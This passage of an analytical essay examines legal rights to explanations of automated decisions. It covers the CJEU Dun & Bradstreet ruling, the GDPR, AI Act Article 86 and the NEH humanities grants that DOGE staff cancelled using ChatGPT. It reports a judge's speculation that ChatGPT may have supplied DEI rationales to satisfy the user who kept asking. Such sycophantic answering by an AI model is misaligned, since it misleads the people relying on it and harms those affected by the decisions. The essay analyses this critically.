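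A language model can work from incorrect data because the file is wrong or because the model misreads it, as with the caseworker's note in the grant example. In either case, the applicant can ask the lender to correct or clarify the sentence in question and run the model again. A single changed decision is weak evidence that the error caused the refusal, because rewording alone can change the decision. A fairer test would compare, say, 20 runs with the corrected sentence and 20 with the original sentence reworded but still wrong. If the model approves the applicant in 17 of the first 20 runs and only 2 of the second 20, the error in the file almost certainly made the difference.

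Missing facts are easier to introduce, because a language model has no fixed set of fields and can read any new document added to the prompt. The systems in Priest's study responded strongly to relevant facts. With GPT-4o-mini, complaints edited to include a documented bank error and a financial loss won money 91.5 percentage points more often than complaints edited to make the problem the customer's own fault. But a language model had invented the bank errors for the experiment, and the systems deciding the complaints saw no independent evidence of them. A changed decision would therefore show the lender that the applicant's new fact matters if it is true, but someone would still have to verify it.

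## What EU law requires an explanation to contain

An applicant can rarely get evidence about a refusal unless the law requires the lender to provide it. In the European Union, the most important such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. The court's interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

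### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her unlikely to pay €10 a month reliably. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because the information was a trade secret.

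The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court.

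The Vienna court appointed an expert to help it decide what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For instance, everyone aged 25 to 34 might get the same value for age. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account.

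There was good reason to check the agency's explanation. The score CK had received indicated very good credit standing, yet she was refused the contract because she had been assessed as not creditworthy. The explanation was easy to understand, but it seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

In February 2022, the Vienna court referred questions to the CJEU. It asked what "meaningful information" must contain, whether the information must be enough to let CK contest the decision, and whether she must be able to check that it is accurate. It also asked what should happen if the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

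### The right to contest and the right to know

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

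Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, the person can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn what consequences the processing may have for them.

These articles left a possible gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have had to explain its logic, and the bank could not have explained the calculation because it had never seen it. According to passages reproduced in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*,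 the Court noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" and warned of "a lacuna in legal protection". It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that SCHUFA did not settle how much the agency must then explain. The CJEU had paused CK's case until that judgment, and the Vienna court kept its questions because the judgment had not answered them.

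SCHUFA might also help the grant applicant if her council were in the EU. If the officer signs whatever the model drafts, the applicant could argue that the model's answer is the real decision. But SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court might rule differently when an employee is supposed to check the draft.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Scholars had argued about this for years. Recital 71 of the GDPR lists four safeguards: human intervention, the chance to express a view, an explanation of the decision, and the chance to challenge it. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Article 22, which is binding, includes all of these safeguards except the explanation.

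In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that lawmakers had deliberately left a right to an explanation of individual decisions out of the GDPR. They read Article 15 as requiring only general information about how a system works, which a company could write before it had made a decision about anyone. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision, and a general description often would not.

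The CJEU sided with the broader reading. It held that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Using the recital to interpret Article 15, it found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The ruling resolves the dispute for decisions covered by Article 22, but it does not give people a right under the GDPR to an explanation of every decision in which a model played some part.

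### What the agency had to tell CK

The Court compared the words used for "meaningful" in the different language versions of Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant". The Spanish and Polish versions stress importance, while the English and German words can mean either that information is understandable or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation, even an accurate one, must be both understandable and useful.

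The CJEU ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the agency used them. Because the explanation must describe what was actually applied, it must be what researchers call faithful. The agency also had to give CK access to the profile behind the refusal and explain why that profile differed from the favourable score the agency had shown her.

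Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. A statistician could use a 200-term formula to recalculate CK's score, but CK might still not realise that she was refused the contract because of her address. The Court added that the complexity of a calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. A company might claim to have followed the Court's suggestion by giving CK only the counterfactual that suited the company. However, the Court referred to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which supports reporting the effect of each item of data instead of a single item that the company finds convenient.

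### Who gets to see the trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's recitals, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

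This lets CK have the explanation checked, although she can't check it herself. The authority could examine the formula and other customers' scores, confirm that the agency's account matches them, and give CK only the account. She would have to trust the authority's expertise, but the agency would no longer be the only one assessing its explanation.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published on a consumer law blog, calls this a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. The judgment also did not end CK's dispute, because the CJEU only interprets the law and the Vienna court had to decide what the agency must give her.

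### A possible right to stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have a legal right to the stronger kinds of evidence they recommend: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the data, and relevant facts the model did not use. They point out that a legal "explanation" could include letting an applicant test the model on different inputs or telling her how uncertain its decision was, and need not be the output of a standard explanation method. They also cite recital 71, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

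The argument is strongest where the data contain errors, because the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 entitles people to see their data and check its accuracy. The right to express a point of view lets an applicant introduce new facts, but it does not specify how much weight the lender should give them. The Court suggested something close to testing different inputs but left open who would choose them.

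The argument is weakest for disagreement among models. The Court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a lender that trained one model did not apply the nine others it might have trained. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training more models would be a burden and that open access could expose a company's secrets. They reply that a right to contest a decision is useless without evidence, and that a company that can't provide the evidence should perhaps not automate the decision. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should require, but the judgment does not require that much.

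### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated. The EU's AI Act contains another right that also applies when a person makes the decision. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can request an explanation if all of these conditions hold:

- An organisation made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
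- The decision has legal effects or affects her similarly significantly.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with a model's help.

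Annex III covers assessments of creditworthiness and of eligibility for essential public benefits, which might include the hardship grant. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the lawyer Jade Kowalski in *AI Act* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of human involvement. So the council could not avoid Article 86 just because an officer signs the letters. But it might argue that a general-purpose chatbot was never intended for assessing grants, or that the model only drafted a letter after the officer had decided.

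BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case also applies to Article 86. On this view, an explanation must be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights and complain about it. BEUC cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to know depends on which other rights they have. For example, people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and need to know which factors counted to use a right against discrimination.

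Both laws use the word "meaningful", but they require organisations to explain different things. Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not to the procedure applied to someone's data. A council might comply by telling the applicant that the model recommended refusal, that the officer followed the recommendation after checking the file, and that the missing bank statements were decisive. That would tell her little about the model, but it might help her contest the refusal more than an account of the model's computation would.

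### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed parts of it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, notes that the general date stayed the same except for provisions with their own dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, likewise gives 2 August as the start for everything not already in force or postponed.

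The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those sections will apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and contains the right to an explanation. On a literal reading, that right has applied since 2 August 2026.

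However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no such system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the list in Annex III already exists, and that lawmakers would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The applicant's reading fits the wording of the postponement better, but the text does not settle the question.

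Under a separate transitional rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a bank that introduces a scoring system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might never have to answer a request under Article 86. The GDPR is therefore a safer legal basis for challenging an automated credit refusal in December 2026.

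That basis could change too, because the Commission proposed a second omnibus regulation in November 2025 that would amend the GDPR. The draft would rewrite the opening of Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that a committee of the European Parliament had yet to decide on the draft, and the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). The current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

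### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is narrower but more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Act's implementing regulation does not allow the lender to say only that she missed the required score. The lender must name the principal reasons it actually had, even if their relevance is not obvious.

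But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender may be able to list just "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. CK could ask for more, since she is entitled to learn how the agency used her data. The American duty also covers only credit, so it did not help people who lost humanities grants after officials consulted ChatGPT.

### If a language model had scored CK

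Suppose the agency had pasted CK's record into a language model and asked for a score from 0 to 100, and the phone company had refused anyone below 50. The agency could describe much of this procedure without researching the model. It could tell her which data it put in the prompt, what instructions it gave, what the cut-off was and whether anyone reviewed the result. She could challenge any of these, for example if the prompt contained an old address or told the model to be wary of young customers.

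It is harder to explain how the model got from her record to the score. The table shows whether the methods from earlier sections meet the Court's two demands.

| Explanation | Does it describe the procedure actually applied? | Could CK use it to challenge the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written after the score | Unreliably; it may leave out what mattered | Yes, but she might be disputing a reason that played no part |
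| Chain of thought written before the score | Partly; it may contain real steps and omit others | Yes, if a step is wrong |
| Attribution to passages in her record | Partly; it measures which passages affected the score | Yes, if a passage is wrong or irrelevant |
| Tracing to training data | No; it doesn't show how the model used her data | Hardly |
| Attribution graph | Partly; it is a hypothesis about some of the steps | Only with an expert's help |
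| Linear probe | No; it shows what information was present, not whether the model used it | It might justify further tests |
| Description of activations in words | Uncertain; individual statements may be false | Not safely, because she couldn't check them |
| Changing her record and repeating the run | Partly; it shows how the score responds, but not the steps in between | Yes |

The agency would need some evidence that the model's rationale was faithful before presenting it as the procedure actually applied. The rationale would be the easiest explanation to send and would probably read well, but it could repeat the fault in the real case, where CK received a clear account that did not fit the result.

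A stored chain of thought about CK would probably count as her personal data. The CJEU noted that the GDPR's information rules can cover data that a company itself generates about a person, and Article 15 gives her a right to a copy of her data. If the chain of thought contained a claim that she had missed three payments when she had missed none, she could point out that specific error.

Changing the record comes closest to the Court's own suggestion. Suppose the agency runs each version 50 times, with these invented results:

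| Version of CK's record | Average score | Runs scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42 | 9 of 50 |
| One late payment removed | 46 | 16 of 50 |
| Ten years older | 44 | 12 of 50 |
| Address in a neighbouring district | 61 | 44 of 50 |

CK could understand this table and see that her address made the largest difference. She might reply that the address is out of date, that she has paid every bill since moving there, or that the district is a proxy for ethnic origin. The agency should also reword the original record without changing its facts and run it through the model again, because wording alone can change the score.

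She could also argue from the first row, where nine of the 50 runs would have got her the contract. The random draw is part of how the agency produced her score, so an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" should arguably mention that another run might have approved her. For the same reason, the objection to comparing a lender's model with others it never used does not apply here.

The agency could do such runs on another company's model, but most of the other methods in the first table need access that the developer may not give it. The phone company would then be relying on the agency, and the agency on a developer that had never heard of CK, so the gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA could reappear one step further back. SCHUFA does not settle whether the developer would owe her anything. But under the judgment in her own case, the agency could not claim that the model was too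 complicated to explain as an excuse.

A data protection authority could check the agency's table by repeating the runs if it had the same prompt, settings and version of the model. The CJEU decided CK's case more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in her favour, and developers often withdraw models sooner than that. The agency would therefore have to run the variations around the time of the decision and keep the results.

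## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

An agency that keeps its prompts and a model's answers creates evidence that people can later use to challenge its decisions. Officials who used ChatGPT to help cancel US humanities grants had kept their prompts and its answers, but the grantees had to sue to see them.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, research, archives and museums. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, received termination notices. It was the largest mass termination in the agency's history. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January, had chosen the grants. Neither had any experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. In *Opinion and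 Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what they did.

### One question for every project

NEH staff had already reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. Following orders from President Trump, they rated each grant's connection to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), environmental justice and "gender ideology" as low, medium, high or not applicable. Fox also searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants".

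Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He submitted the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet with a standard prompt asking whether each project did "relate at all to DEI". ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and adding an explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

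The test was so broad that almost any grant could meet it. ChatGPT labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It gave the same label to digitising old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. For a history of plastics in American cities, it mentioned the industry's influence on local officials and added "#DEI" without connecting the two.

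Fox copied the answers into his lists of grants, under the heading "DEI Rationale", and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale made clear that it was unrelated to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

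### An anthology of Jewish fiction

One of the cancelled grants supported *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to its description, the project was about how people can bear witness to mass destruction, remember the victims and go on living. ChatGPT answered that the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights witnessing, memory and resilience. The spreadsheet row with this answer also contained the label "#DEI".

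This rationale summarizes the description accurately, but it is an incomplete reason for calling the book DEI, because ChatGPT never explained what makes Jewish writers or the Holocaust a matter of DEI. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether such rationales made sense. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

The anthology's grant ended with the others, and the notices did not include ChatGPT's rationales. In one version of the notice, DOGE staff wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". They had not checked whether any particular grantee had broken the terms. So ChatGPT's one-line rationale was closer to the real reason for ending the anthology's grant than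 the official letter was.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds, one of which was that DOGE had no authority to make them. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, advised by a council of private citizens, and no law gave DOGE power over those grants. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon rejected this because McDonald had told Fox in writing that the decision was Fox's, DOGE had overruled McDonald's requests, and Fox had sent the notices himself.

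The terminations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government can choose its own message, and Congress can limit what it pays for, but NEH grants support the work of private scholars and writers. McMahon held that officials may not cancel such a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they think it expresses. She found that they also violated the amendment by treating grants as suspect because the Biden administration had awarded them.

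The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits when the government may treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which the rationale made clear that ChatGPT had labelled a project as DEI solely because it involved a group defined by such a characteristic. She compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT labelled a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". The comparison alone would be weak evidence, since the projects differed in more than ethnicity, but the reason ChatGPT gave for labelling the first one as DEI was that it recognised Chinese American veterans.

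Some accounts of the ruling are inaccurate or incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* says the NEH chairperson signed the notices, but DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature, which is part of the evidence that they had taken over his role. A legal summary on SDNY Blog discusses free speech and DOGE's lack of authority but leaves out equal protection, the ground for which the wording of the rationales mattered most. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, announced that it had won "on all counts", but it was describing its own motion (ACLS, 2026). McMahon did not decide another group of plaintiffs' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by agencies. She therefore did not rule on whether relying on ChatGPT's answers was arbitrary, and none of her three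 grounds prohibits an agency from using AI.

### Whose classification was it?

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test, and then adopted the answers wholesale. She pointed out that lawyers whom courts have punished for filing citations invented by an AI system could have offered the same excuse. Her general rule is that when officials adopt AI-generated classifications in an official action, the classifications become the government's own.

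The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Fox why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI. He testified, "It's focused on a singular race," defending ChatGPT's rationale as one he shared.

The rationales could therefore serve as evidence whether or not they were faithful. Suppose ChatGPT had said yes to the anthology because of the word "resilience", and had mentioned Jewish writers only because they were in the title. Its rationale would then misdescribe how it reached its answer, but Fox would still have cancelled the grant because of a sentence about Jewish writers. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the DEI label was enough to mark a grant for termination.

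McMahon speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him, though the ruling doesn't depend on this. Her explanation is possible, but the words "at all" could also account for many of the answers, since most humanities projects have some connection to culture or identity. Someone could test her suggestion by submitting the descriptions in separate chats, keeping the question the same but changing what the user says they hope to find. If the answers changed to match the user's stated hopes, she would probably be right.

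### Twenty-seven documents, then 3,700

The grantees knew almost none of this when they sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the main officials under oath.

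| Evidence | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|
| The prompt | DOGE was looking for any link to DEI, not for poor scholarship or broken grant terms |
| The spreadsheets | Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into his lists |
| The text of the rationales | ChatGPT labelled many projects because they involved a particular race, religion or sex |
| Fox's and Cavanaugh's testimony | They had not read the applications, and Fox agreed with rationales that singled out a group |
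| McDonald's email | DOGE had the final say |

Before this disclosure, McMahon thought the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but not on DOGE's lack of authority. Afterwards they won on both, and on an equal protection claim they had added only after seeing the new evidence. In Stewart's collection of legal challenges, people with access to evidence won more often, but their cases might have been stronger to begin with. In this case, the judge and the plaintiffs stayed the same while the evidence changed. The comparison is still imperfect, because McMahon applied a different legal test at each stage and the lawyers had more time to develop their arguments.

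The plaintiffs were also fortunate that Fox had worked in spreadsheets. If he had typed his questions into ChatGPT and saved only a list of grants to cancel, they would have had much less evidence for their equal protection claim. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app, and had set some of their messages to delete themselves. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages.

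### Would it have helped to look inside ChatGPT?

OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, could in principle have produced an attribution graph for the answer about the anthology. A graph that traced the "yes" to features for Jewish subjects would have supported what the plaintiffs could already read in the rationale. If the graph had instead traced the answer to features for memory and trauma, the government could have argued that ChatGPT had not classified the anthology by religion or ethnicity. But Fox had still acted on a rationale that named Jewish writers, and neither graph would have given DOGE authority over the grants.

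Even a perfect explanation of ChatGPT's answer would also have left out much of the decision. A yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, and Cavanaugh testified that a DEI-related grant could not go on the list of grants to keep. But DOGE also rejected McDonald's request to spare projects unrelated to DEI and kept only about 40 grants, so a no gave little protection. It could therefore be true but misleading to tell a grantee that ChatGPT would have answered no to a differently worded description, because DOGE might still have cancelled the grant, also unlawfully, for being a "Biden grant".

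Looking inside the model might matter more if its stated reasons were neutral. Suppose an agency asks a model to rate proposals for scholarly quality, and the model gives low ratings to projects on Jewish history, citing vague methods. The agency's officials never mention religion and say they didn't know it played a part. Applicants could try submitting matched proposals that differ only in subject, but nobody can remove the Jewish writers from an anthology of Jewish writers without changing the project. Researchers with access to the model could leave the text alone and alter the activations that represent the project's Jewish subject. If the ratings then rose much more than after random changes of the same size, this would be good evidence that the model had marked the projects down for their subject.

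The applicants might still lose, because McMahon dealt with classifications that officials could read and had adopted. Another court would have to decide whether an agency also adopts a criterion hidden inside a model, or whether the applicants must prove that the agency's officials meant to discriminate.

### Reinstated, but not paid

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from ending the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone. Grantees who want the money may have to sue for it separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the US government.

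The government had argued that the whole dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's powers, not on their grant agreements, and because that court cannot issue the orders they wanted. This may be the most vulnerable part of her ruling. In 2025, the Supreme Court issued emergency orders at least partly in the government's favor in two other grant disputes. In one of them, Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought that a district court probably had no jurisdiction over the terminations themselves. McMahon reads both orders narrowly because they were temporary and concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

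It is unclear whether the government has appealed against her ruling. The appeal ACLS describes was brought by the plaintiffs over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and the appeals court scheduled argument for 29 May 2026. Other cases suggest what a government appeal might involve. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers concentrated on jurisdiction in that dispute too. Appeal judges could also question the free-speech ground. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges in another case questioned whether cuts to a charity's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. If the jurisdiction argument failed, the government would still have to defeat the finding that DOGE lacked authority, which applies to every grant in the case.

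### Who else could win like this

Few people could bring a lawsuit that needed thousands of government documents. The plaintiffs included the American Council of Learned Societies, which has 81 member organisations, and the Authors Guild, which represents more than 14,000 writers. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, lost the last $10,000 of a $60,000 grant, and that sum alone would hardly have made such a lawsuit worth bringing.

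McMahon allowed Goldstein and six other grantees to represent everyone in a similar position because DOGE officials had used common criteria and nearly identical notices instead of judging each project individually. The government objected that the court would have to examine whether each grant really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the relevant question was why DOGE had ended the grant. If a council officer discussed each application with a chatbot in a different way, the applicants would have less in common and might have to sue one by one.

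The plaintiffs also had to wait about a year after filing their lawsuits to win. Elizabeth Kadetsky's grant, to write about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities, required her to take a year's leave from her university. It was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after it would have ended.

The government also made the case easier by admitting that it ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. Someone challenging a private lender or foundation could seldom count on such an admission, and could not use the constitutional claims that succeeded here, because the First Amendment and equal protection restrict the government. The grantees had no right like CK's under EU law to an explanation of an automated decision. If a private foundation asked ChatGPT the same question about the same anthology and cancelled its grant,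 the editors would need some other legal claim before a court could order the foundation to show them the spreadsheet.
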